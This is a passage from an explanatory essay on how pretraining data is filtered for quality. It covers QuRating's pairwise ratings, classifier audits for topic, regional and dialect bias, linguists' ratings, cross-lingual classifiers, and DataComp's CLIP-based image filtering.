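They also tried extending the ratings to unrated pages by grouping similar pages into clusters. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a sample from each cluster, and they kept or dropped whole clusters, splitting those with mixed ratings. With FineWeb-Edu's prompt, the average gain over the eight tests was 4.4%, compared with 1.3% for the classifier. With a prompt about general quality, it was 4.6%. Asking about education therefore made little difference to the average gain, but the educational prompt did better on ARC and MMLU, and the general one on HellaSwag. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison with the classifier inconclusive, because Gemini rated the pages in one case and Llama in the other.

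### QuRating: comparing pages in pairs

At Princeton, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, wanted to know which human ideas of quality are useful for training. They chose four and wrote a question for each, which they put to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, about two pieces of text at a time:

| Quality | Which text... |
|---|---|
| Writing style | has a more polished and beautiful style? |
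| Facts and trivia | contains more facts and trivia, especially obscure ones? |
| Educational value | has more clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers? |
| Required expertise | takes more expertise and prior knowledge to understand? |

QuRating used pairs because GPT-3.5 compared texts more reliably than it graded them. The researchers tested this on ten texts they had ranked by writing style, from a passage of an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel down to a string of random characters. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's order and theirs was 0.61 when it graded each text from 1 to 10, and 0.79 when it compared the texts in pairs. Ignoring ties, it agreed with the researchers on about 36 of the 45 possible pairs when grading and about 40 when comparing.

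For the full project, GPT-3.5 judged 250,000 pairs of short extracts for each quality, at a total cost of $2,820. Its choices tended to depend on the order of the texts in the prompt, despite instructions to ignore it, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged repeated answers.

A filter needs a score for each page, so the comparisons have to become numbers. Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If pages A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

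probability that the judge picks B over A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A))).

Suppose that A is an advertisement for beekeeping suits and B is the beekeeper's page, and that GPT-3.5 picks B for educational value in 18 of 20 answers. The probability is 0.9, so

s_B − s_A = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Only the difference between scores matters, so we can give the advertisement a score of 0 and the beekeeper's page 2.2. If GPT-3.5 then picks a textbook passage on pollination over the beekeeper's page in 15 of 20 answers, the passage scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher, or 3.3. The formula predicts that GPT-3.5 would pick the passage over the advertisement about 96% of the time, although GPT-3.5 has never compared the two.

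Real judgments don't fit together this neatly, so the method chooses the scores that make the judgments most likely. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to produce these scores from the text alone. It correctly predicted more than 93% of the judgments held out from training. They then used it to score 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, books, code and papers.

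### Why sampling beat taking the top pages

Wettig and colleagues then selected 30 billion tokens by each quality in two ways. One was to take the pages with the highest scores. The other was to draw pages at random, with

chance of drawing page i proportional to exp(s_i / τ).

The temperature τ controls how much the scores matter. As τ approaches 0, the method takes only the top-scoring pages, and when τ is very large, all pages are about equally likely to be drawn. QuRating scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and got its best results with τ = 2. At that setting, a page two standard deviations above the average is only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average page.

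QuRating trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection and tested it on ten tasks. Accuracy is averaged over the tasks, and perplexity is measured on held-out text from SlimPajama.

| Selected by | Accuracy, top pages | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity, top pages | Perplexity, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4% | 45.0% | 10.53 | 8.90 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8% | 46.2% | 10.56 | 8.91 |
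| Educational value | 46.7% | 46.7% | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9% | 46.0% | 11.54 | 8.93 |

Random selection gave an accuracy of 44.9% and a perplexity of 8.96. Sampling by educational value improved the results on all ten tasks and did about as well as random selection with 50% more training data (46.8%). After both models were trained further to follow instructions, GPT-4 preferred the one trained on educational pages to the one trained on randomly selected pages in 57.3% of comparisons.

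For every quality, sampling pages gave much lower perplexity than taking only the top-rated ones, and for three of the four it gave higher average accuracy. For educational value, average accuracy was equal, but the top pages improved reading comprehension and worsened world knowledge, while sampling improved both. The top pages probably did worse because they cover too few of the subjects people write about. Training on the pages that required the most expertise lowered accuracy on three tests of common sense from 55.0% to 48.7%. Training on the pages that required the least expertise, or on those with the fewest facts, raised accuracy on all three. GPT-3's random threshold served a similar purpose to sampling by letting in some low-scoring pages.

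Some developers still use scores this way. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company kept the highest-scoring 45% of its English web text and repeated the top pages up to about twice. This was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than repeating all the kept pages equally.

Writing style was the least useful quality. Sampling by it gave the lowest perplexity in the table (8.90) but barely changed accuracy. Together with the weak results for readability formulas, this suggests that training on well-written text does little to help a model answer test questions. It might help more with a model meant for writing, but none of the ten tasks tested writing.

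### What a rating defines

Both methods define quality as one language model's interpretation of a human notion that researchers describe in a prompt. A prompt has an advantage over a reference set because anyone can read it and object to the criteria. For example, a teacher could point out that FineWeb-Edu's prompt never mentions accuracy, whereas it is hard to say what GPT-3's filter learned from WebText.

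However, the model's ratings may not match what the researchers meant by the words in the prompt. Wettig and colleagues found that some pages with high scores for educational value were about schools and universities but taught nothing. The scores also favoured English Wikipedia articles over those in other languages, although the prompt had told GPT-3.5 to ignore language.

The researchers checked GPT-3.5 against their own opinions, and it agreed with them on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the quality being judged. But they had picked easy cases, and most web pages fall somewhere between the good and bad examples they used. For educational value, the good examples included textbooks and explanations from Khan Academy, a teaching site, and the bad ones included gossip and transcripts of reality television.

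### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

If the scores measure what a page teaches, they shouldn't change much when somebody rewrites the page without adding information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, whose rewritten pages passed filters that had rejected the originals, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 change only the presentation of each page, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two that Nvidia had trained to imitate ratings by different language models.

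| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nvidia, ratings by Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nvidia, ratings by Nemotron-4 | 1.18 | 1.59 |

FineWeb-Edu's scores rose the least on average, but about 1% of the rewritten pages passed a stricter cut-off of 4. In another test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, average scores rose in every area.

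Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz see this as a vulnerability, since anyone who wanted to slip material into training data could write it in an encyclopedic style. But a higher score is not always a mistake, because FineWeb-Edu's prompt rewards coherence and clear writing, and a model may well learn more from a tidy explanation than from a messy one with the same facts. The experiment shows that the scores depend partly on presentation. Testing whether that is a fault would require training some models on the rewritten pages and others on the originals, then comparing their performance.

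The agreement between the three classifiers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same embedding model. That model can process only 512 tokens at a time, which is too few to cover a long page.

The study also had three students rate each of 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's. That is a large gap on a scale where a one-point difference often determines whether a page is kept. But the researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

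### Carrying a classifier from one language to another

Most quality classifiers are trained on English, and many languages have too little vetted text to train one. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on some languages can filter others. They trained theirs on reference sets, mainly exam questions, instructions with answers, and chatbot conversations. Its inputs were embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages that gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, even in different languages.

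They trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to score French pages. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the best-scoring French pages:

| French pages selected by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 39.5% |
| Classifier trained on French | 40.9% |
| Classifier trained on Nordic languages | 41.5% |
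| Classifier trained on Romance languages other than French | 40.6% |

The Nordic classifier's lead over the French one is too small to mean much, because changing the random sample used to train a classifier could shift the French results by 0.8 points. But the Nordic classifier was trained without any French examples, and it still did about as well as the French one and clearly better than no classifier.

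The Romance classifier's ranking matched the French one less closely, with a correlation of 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that it learned features of Spanish and Italian grammar that don't carry over to French. But they also gave it a different reference set from the Nordic classifier's, which could be a simpler explanation.

A classifier trained on many languages beat single-language ones by 1.0 points in Spanish and about 0.5 in Chinese and Arabic, but did slightly worse in French. Its reference set was also larger, so the gains may not come from the extra languages. The share of pages kept mattered more in French, where keeping the top 15% instead of the top 10% raised accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%.

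It is unclear exactly what carries over. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned the format of their reference sets, such as the layout of questions and answers, which looks much the same in every language. The reference sets also included questions from versions of MMLU and from Include, another exam benchmark, and the researchers tested the trained models on both benchmarks. The filter may therefore have favoured pages that resemble the tests.

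A classifier is less likely to transfer to other languages without multilingual embeddings. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard and found that FineWeb-Edu's English classifier had an F1 score of about 0.5 on Portuguese pages, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained on ratings of Portuguese pages.

### Which raters current datasets use

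Developers of open datasets and models now use both kinds of classifier, those trained on reference sets and those trained on a language model's ratings:

- The reference set for DCLM's classifier, from 2024, combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions, with top-scoring answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Reddit's voters therefore still influence which pages developers keep.
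- Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers and sorts pages into five tiers, according to Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*.
- IBM's GneissWeb adds classifiers for science, education, technology and medicine to its quality score. *GneissWeb* (2025) explains that quality scores in such subjects follow a different pattern from those on the rest of the web.
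- FineWeb2-HQ, which covers 20 languages, uses reference sets like those in the cross-lingual experiments.
- Reflection AI trained its own classifier for Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on several hundred thousand pages that a language model had labelled as good or bad.

These classifiers' scores agree only in part. Ostendorff, of the Common Crawl Foundation, scored 3 million pages from 532,628 websites with ten classifiers. He compared each site's median score with the share of its pages that passed GneissWeb's filter. A rank correlation of 1 means the two measures put the sites in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.53 for Nemotron-CC's classifiers, 0.29 for a faster imitation of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and −0.06 for DCLM's.

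Language may explain much of DCLM's result. Its classifier, which was trained on English text, gave a median score of 0.29 to sites in other languages and 0.0005 to English sites. A developer who applied it before removing other languages would keep many pages just because they weren't in English.

Reflection AI compared classifiers on English pages and also found little agreement. One of its measures was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

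| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages labelled by a language model (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Difficult pages that people picked by hand (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| About 100 pages ranked by a language model (rank correlation) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The company's own classifier was bound to do well on the first test, because it had learned from pages labelled by the same language model. The hand-picked pages are a more independent check, but there were few of them, and the company chose them to expose particular mistakes, such as rejecting well-written pages on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did little better than guessing on the hand-picked pages, perhaps because such pages are rarely suitable for schools.

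Disagreement between raters doesn't always lead to very different models. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of English and French models, compares four datasets by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu and the top 10% of pages by the project's own classifier gave the strongest results, and the developers used both. Reflection AI found a clearer difference when it trained models on the same English web text but used different classifiers to choose which pages to repeat. Training with DCLM's classifier took about 35% more computing power than training with the company's own to reach the same loss on general web text.

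## School newspapers, personal websites and linguists' ratings: whether the definitions agree

When two filters disagree about a page, researchers can't tell from the scores alone which one is wrong. They need to check the scores against independent evidence, such as who wrote the text, how a person graded it, or how well a model performs after training on it.

### American school newspapers

Most web pages give little information about their authors. Gururangan and colleagues studied high school newspapers instead, because a school has an address and the US Census publishes data on the area around it. They collected 910,000 articles published by 1,410 schools between 2010 and 2019. They scored the articles with a replica of the GPT-3 filter, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the reference set. The replica classified about 92% of test documents correctly.

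The school articles scored lower than professional news, unsurprisingly, since the reference set contains so much professional news. But the scores also depended heavily on the subject. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, scored on a scale from 0 to 1, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 0.35 higher than those about food, and those about sport scored about 0.25 higher. Doubling the length of an article added 0.09 to its score, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 0.05.

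Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and ran a regression, which estimates how the average changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same:

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County is 14 percentage points less rural | +0.01 |
| 17 percentage points more local adults have degrees | +0.01 |
| Local homes are worth twice as much | +0.01 |
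| Four times as many students | +0.01 |
| Public instead of private | +0.015 |

Each effect is small, but they add up. One hypothetical public school has 300 students in an entirely rural county, where 15% of local adults have degrees and the typical home is worth $100,000. Another has 1,200 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the typical home is worth $800,000. The regression predicts that the second school's articles would score about 0.14 higher on average. Under OpenAI's random threshold, an article that scores 0.34 is about twice as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.20, though both chances are around 1% or less.

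All these characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14). The regression also doesn't adjust for topic or article length, although both mattered a great deal in the opinion pieces. A rural school may score low because its newspaper runs short announcements, not because of how its students write. The filter would still discard more of that school's text.

It is also unclear which characteristic matters most. When the researchers added each county's Republican vote share in 2016, the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. They left politics out of the main analysis because they thought wealth and geography were more plausible influences on students' writing than parents' votes. That seems reasonable, but rural counties vote Republican so consistently that these data can't show which characteristic is responsible.

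### Fact-checkers, examiners and the Pulitzer Prize

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three human standards, the first of which was factual reliability. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). Although this p-value is just above the usual limit of 0.05, any difference in a sample this large is likely to be small. The p-value implies that the share of articles above any given score differed between the two groups by at most about two percentage points.

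The ratings apply to whole outlets, though, and an unreliable outlet may publish many accurate stories. So the result is good evidence that the filter can't pick out the outlets fact-checkers trust, but it doesn't directly test whether the filter can detect false statements.

The second standard was the grades that examiners gave 12,100 essays in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Their correlation with the filter's scores was 0.12, so grades account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. The filter gave essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are an average score of about 0.74, and essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide an average of about 0.05. The travel essays tended to describe personal experiences.

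The third was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning nonfiction and novels scored fairly well, but poetry and plays scored lower than the self-published novels in BookCorpus, a collection that developers used to train several early language models.

These standards have biases of their own. Gururangan and colleagues cite a finding that 84% of Pulitzer winners since 1918 were white and 84% were men. OpenAI never said that its filter could grade essays or judge poetry, so low agreement with these standards doesn't prove that the filter worked badly. But people who hear that GPT-3's developers kept "high-quality" pages might assume the pages were accurate or well written, and the filter's scores are poor evidence of either.

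### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined ten filters, rather than just the GPT-3 filter, on a much wider range of text than school newspapers. The researchers found 10.3 million English-language websites with a page on which the owners describe themselves, and used software to extract the site's topic and, where possible, the owner's occupation and country. They then ran the filters on another page chosen at random from each site.

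Four of the filters were classifiers that differed only in their reference sets. The others were CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity score, Gopher's rules, and four programs that detect whether a page is in English. For most of the filters, Lucy and colleagues looked at which pages landed in the top and bottom tenths of the scores. If a topic made no difference, 10% of its pages would fall in each. The table gives the topics with the highest shares:

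| Filter | Highest share in the top tenth | Highest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the GPT-3 filter | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Classifier trained on OpenWebText2 | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Classifier trained on pages Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% |
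| Wikipedia perplexity | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |
| fastText (English detector) | Blogs, 22% | Women's fashion, 21% |
| CLD3 (English detector) | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Women's fashion, 19% |

Two other English detectors, CLD2 and langdetect, gave the same score to so many pages that this comparison doesn't work for them. Gopher's rules, which either keep or drop a page, dropped 47% of the fashion pages and 19% of the legal ones, most often for being too short.

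Some of these losses matter little. Lucy and colleagues read sample pages from the topics that filters removed most and found many lists of product names and specifications, which had probably accompanied photographs. A model that reads only text would learn little from them. A filter is harder to defend when it ranks a cleaning company's page below a university's because Wikipedia has more articles about universities.

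The differences between occupations mostly match the differences between topics. The GPT-3 replica put 38% of correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' in its top tenth, but 33% of home inspectors' and 24% of realtors' in its bottom tenth. The classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites put 25% of quilters' pages in its bottom tenth. Sopranos' results depend on the filter. The Wikipedia classifier put 33% of their pages in its top tenth, while CLD3 put 19% in its bottom tenth, perhaps because the pages contain many Italian and German names.

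People in more prestigious occupations also tended to get higher scores from the four classifiers and from Wikipedia perplexity, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.23). Pay correlated significantly only with perplexity and Gopher's rules, both at about 0.21.

The English detectors produced the largest regional gaps. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, while Gopher's rules removed 31% of East Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones. These gaps arose partly because 29% of the East Asian sites were about industrial equipment, a topic many filters score low. After adjusting for topic and length, all four English detectors still gave Asian sites the lowest scores of any region. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and on others the detectors mistook English text full of foreign names for a different language.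 Lucy and colleagues found no clear link between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

The GPT-3 replica put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, but only 8% of organizations'. The researchers had expected organizations to do better because they can pay for professional writing and editing. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. So the beekeeper's page would probably not be ranked lower just because one person wrote it.

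The suggestion by Lucy and colleagues that some quality classifiers act as topic filters is only partly true. In their regressions, topic, region, length and type of owner together explained 12% of the variation in the GPT-3 replica's scores and 4% in the Wikipedia classifier's, so most of the variation is between pages that are alike in all these respects. *Organize the Web* tested the idea on newer filters by copying the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers select, but choosing pages at random within each category. Matching the mix recovered some of the classifiers' benefit, especially for FineWeb-Edu, but the classifiers themselves still did substantially better, so they must also pick out more useful pages within a topic.

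### Two filters with the same reference set

Lucy and colleagues also measured how similarly the filters ranked the 50 topics by average score:

| Filters compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The four English detectors with one another (average) | 0.87 |
| Wikipedia perplexity and fastText | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia perplexity and the Wikipedia classifier | 0.38 |

The perplexity filter agreed much more with a program for detecting English than with the classifier, even though both filters use Wikipedia as their standard. Their different methods likely explain this. Product codes and foreign words raise a page's perplexity and also confuse English detectors, while the classifier probably responds more to subject matter.

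By Bridgman's condition, the two procedures shouldn't both be called "similarity to Wikipedia", even if Wikipedia is a good standard. A developer who reports only the reference set therefore leaves out much of what determines which pages are kept.

### Linguists' ratings in eleven languages

Neither study trained a model, so neither could show whether pages that people rate highly are good for training. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024) compared linguists' ratings with the performance of trained models. It used four collections of web text: CC100, built with CCNet's method; mC4, a multilingual relative of C4; OSCAR, also from Common Crawl; and MaCoCu, whose developers crawled national domains such as Albania's .al directly.

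Van Noord and colleagues hired two professional linguists for each of eleven European languages, including Icelandic, Maltese and Turkish. For every collection available in a language, the linguists rated 200 paragraphs without knowing where they came from. They used five categories: text in the wrong language, jumbled text, partly broken text, running text with small mistakes, and text good enough to publish. Van Noord and colleagues counted the last two as suitable for training.

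They then further trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on each collection in Albanian, Croatian, Serbian, Icelandic and Slovenian, with one model covering both Croatian and Serbian. They tested the models on four tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and judging whether a writer is committed to a claim. The ranking also included the original model and one trained on all four collections together, so ranks run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

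| Collection | Suitable paragraphs, seven languages | Average rank of trained models, five languages |
|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |

The collections that linguists rated best did not produce the best models. Models trained on CC100 had the best average rank, although those trained on MaCoCu did best in Icelandic. Van Noord and colleagues conclude that human-judged quality does not seem to play a significant role in training. They cite an earlier study of Basque that found no clear relationship either.

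But the collections also differed in size. Linguists found 93% of OSCAR's Slovenian paragraphs suitable, compared with 72% of mC4's, but mC4 had about 27 times as much Slovenian text, so it contained far more suitable text in total. OSCAR had so little that the model went through it 96 times during training. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the models after a fifth of the training. CC100 still came first, and OSCAR now did about as well as MaCoCu. This only partly solved the problem, because the Slovenian model had already gone through OSCAR's text about 19 times by then.

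CC100 may also have had an advantage because XLM-RoBERTa was originally trained on it. Van Noord and colleagues first thought this might be a handicap, since the text would not be new to the model. After seeing the results, they suspected it had helped, partly because CC100 alone did better than all four collections combined, but they left the question open.

The ratings were deliberately simple and mostly concerned whether a paragraph was proper running text in the right language, so a dull or false paragraph could still count as publishable. Even with these simple ratings, the linguists disagreed fairly often, with exact agreement ranging from 47.5% of paragraphs in Montenegrin to 86.5% in Bosnian. XLM-RoBERTa is not designed to write text, so its results may not apply well to chatbots. The study is weak evidence that quality doesn't matter, but good evidence that the share of tidy paragraphs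 is a poor guide for choosing between large collections that someone has already cleaned.

*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports a different result for a model that does write text. Versions of Llama-2-7B trained further on filtered Romanian web pages consistently did better than the one trained further on unfiltered pages. The two studies are compatible because the Romanian filter, modelled on FineWeb-Edu, selected for educational value and not just for complete sentences, and the comparison was between parts of a single collection. The DCLM project also compared filters with human annotators, and similarly found that agreement with people was a poor guide to how well a filter works.

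### Audits of newer filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters on web pages that a dialect classifier had labelled as either African American or White-aligned English. The filters included FineWeb-Edu's and QuRating's, which are trained on a language model's ratings, a type *AboutMe* did not cover. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores to the African American English. The dialect classifier labelled about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American English but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter seems to have cut its share by a factor of about thirty.

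However, the dialect labels are unreliable. Three native speakers checked C4 pages that the classifier had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages labelled with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The experiment on filters used pages with high-confidence labels, so some filters may have been correctly rejecting junk. This might also explain why two of the three exceptions were filters that use Wikipedia as a reference, since *AboutMe* found that a Wikipedia classifier gives high scores to pages about music.

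Keeping more of these pages would not necessarily represent the dialect's speakers better. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 pages containing features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. Deas and colleagues also tested transcripts of real conversations, and 11 of the 16 filters scored them above both song lyrics and tweets. But such transcripts are rare on the web, so the researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

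Toxicity filters have similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's banned-word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

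A quality filter also can't replace a toxicity filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters based on similarity to good documents missed most toxic text, even though they removed far more text overall than the word lists did.

### Language ideology, and judging a selection by its use

Gururangan and colleagues explain their results using the sociolinguistic concept of a language ideology, a set of common, often unspoken beliefs about language that justify how a society uses it, such as the belief that one dialect is more correct than another. They argue that a developer who treats Wikipedia, books and news as the model of good text adopts such an ideology, because their writers are disproportionately educated, urban and well-off. They apply this argument to every filter. Even Gopher's rules, which DeepMind chose partly to avoid favouring certain groups, select for length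 and not for accuracy. They conclude that no text collection is general-purpose.

Gururangan and colleagues accept that developers have to select text, because nobody can take a random sample of everything people have written, and that the best text depends on what the model is for. They ask developers to document their criteria, give reasons for them, and check what they exclude. So a filter's ideology is not by itself a reason to reject the filter. The objection matters when a developer describes a selection as neutral, or when the selection serves the model's users badly.

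Some of the disagreements between filters are also less puzzling when a selection is judged by its use. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a small language model, compares a model trained on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the same number from DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on exam-style tests (MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA), and the DCLM model did better on tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA). A model trained on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better score on most of the tests.

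But someone also has to choose the tests, and Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks come from sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American English. A filter could therefore remove the dialect entirely without lowering a model's scores on these benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu's developers saw how badly their model predicted tweets in the dialect only because they measured this separately.

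## DataComp: judging a dataset by the model it produces

SmolLM2's comparison of FineWeb-Edu with DCLM is easy to interpret because both models had the same amount of training. Most published datasets are harder to compare because each developer also chooses a model, a training method and a budget. A higher score may reflect better data or just longer training. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a contest in which only the data can change. Entrants choose a training set and train a model on it with the organisers' code and settings. The model's average test result determines the dataset's rank.

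That result is Xie's DatasetQuality(D), with the same training budget for every entrant. Entrants can select data by source, wording or any other method, and the same measure applies to all of them, so nobody has to agree in advance on what good data looks like.

### 12.8 billion images and their captions

The first contest was for models that learn from images paired with text. Gadre and colleagues collected the pairs from Common Crawl, matching each image with the alternative text that web pages supply for screen readers and for images that fail to load. They found about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download 40 billion, and got 16.8 billion. They discarded about a fifth of these as sexual or otherwise unsafe, removed near-copies of the test images, and drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest. They called this pool CommonPool. Much of its text is useless, such as the caption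 "IMG_2187.jpg" on a picture of a bicycle.

The contest has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. A training run takes 4 hours on one graphics chip at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 chips at the largest. At each scale, training uses as many pairs, counting repeats, as the pool contains, however many pairs the entrant keeps. An entrant who keeps a quarter of the pool therefore trains on each kept pair four times.

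DataComp tests each finished model on 38 tasks without further training. The best known is ImageNet, where the model must choose the right label for a photograph from 1,000 options. Other tasks involve recognising satellite images, traffic signs or tumour tissue, or matching photographs to captions. Gadre and colleagues also kept three test sets secret for a year to discourage entrants from tuning their data to the public ones.

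The organisers distribute the pool as a list of web addresses, so it shrinks as images disappear from the web. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 99.6 million of the 128 million pairs at the second scale were still available. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) used the smallest scale to test how well an AI agent could devise filters, and by then only 8.77 million of that scale's 12.8 million pairs were left. A new filter's score is therefore comparable with one from 2023 only if researchers rerun the old filter on the remaining pairs.

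### Scoring an image against its caption

The most successful single filter used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One of CLIP's two neural networks turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training makes an image's vector point in a similar direction to its own caption's vector and in a different direction from those of other captions. To label a photograph, software picks the phrase, such as "a photo of a beagle", whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

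The same comparison can show whether a caption fits its image. The measure is the cosine of the angle between image vector u and caption vector v:

cosine = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v),

where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose that a photograph of a beehive has the vector (2, 1, 2), the caption "wooden beehive in a garden" has (0, 3, 0), and "IMG_2187.jpg" has (2, 1, −2). Each vector has length 3. The cosines are

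(2×0 + 1×3 + 2×0) / (3×3) ≈ 0.33 for the description, and

(2×2 + 1×1 − 2×2) / (3×3) ≈ 0.11 for the file name.

Gadre and colleagues got good results with a threshold of 0.243, which keeps 30% of the pool. That filter would keep the hive image when it is paired with its description and drop it when it is paired with the file name. The pair with the description has a cosine of 0.33, which would put it in roughly the top 3% of CommonPool.

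The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. These are results at the second-smallest scale:

| Share of the pool kept | ImageNet accuracy, highest CLIP scores | ImageNet accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 10.7% |
| 30% | 27.3% | not tested |
| 50% | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| 75% | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Accuracy rises and then falls as the filter gets stricter, as Gao found with text. The random column shows that repetition alone does little harm until the dataset becomes very small. Training twice on half the pool was almost as good as training once on all of it.

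Gadre and colleagues did even better by combining the CLIP score with a second filter. They sorted the images into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures and kept only the clusters that best matched ImageNet's training photographs. The pairs that passed both filters became DataComp-1B, a dataset of 1.4 billion pairs. The table compares models of the same design, each of which saw about 13 billion pairs in training:

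| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own 400 million pairs | 75.5% | 61.7 |
| All of CommonPool | 72.3% | 62.1 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 76.4% | 65.0 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 66.3 |

A model trained on DataComp-1B outperformed OpenAI's CLIP, even though CLIP was used to filter the data. But a second filter selected images that resemble ImageNet's, and ImageNet was also the main benchmark. Adding that filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points and the average across all benchmarks by only 1.3, which is a fairer estimate of how much the data improved in general.

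### A more accurate model can be a worse filter

Filtering the pool with CLIP's scores had produced a better CLIP model, but Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that repeating the process with each better model doesn't work. They used a range of CLIP models as filters, trained a new model on each selection, and saw no correlation between a filter's own ImageNet accuracy and that of the model trained on its selection. One model filtered about as well as OpenAI's CLIP despite ImageNet performance 30% lower.

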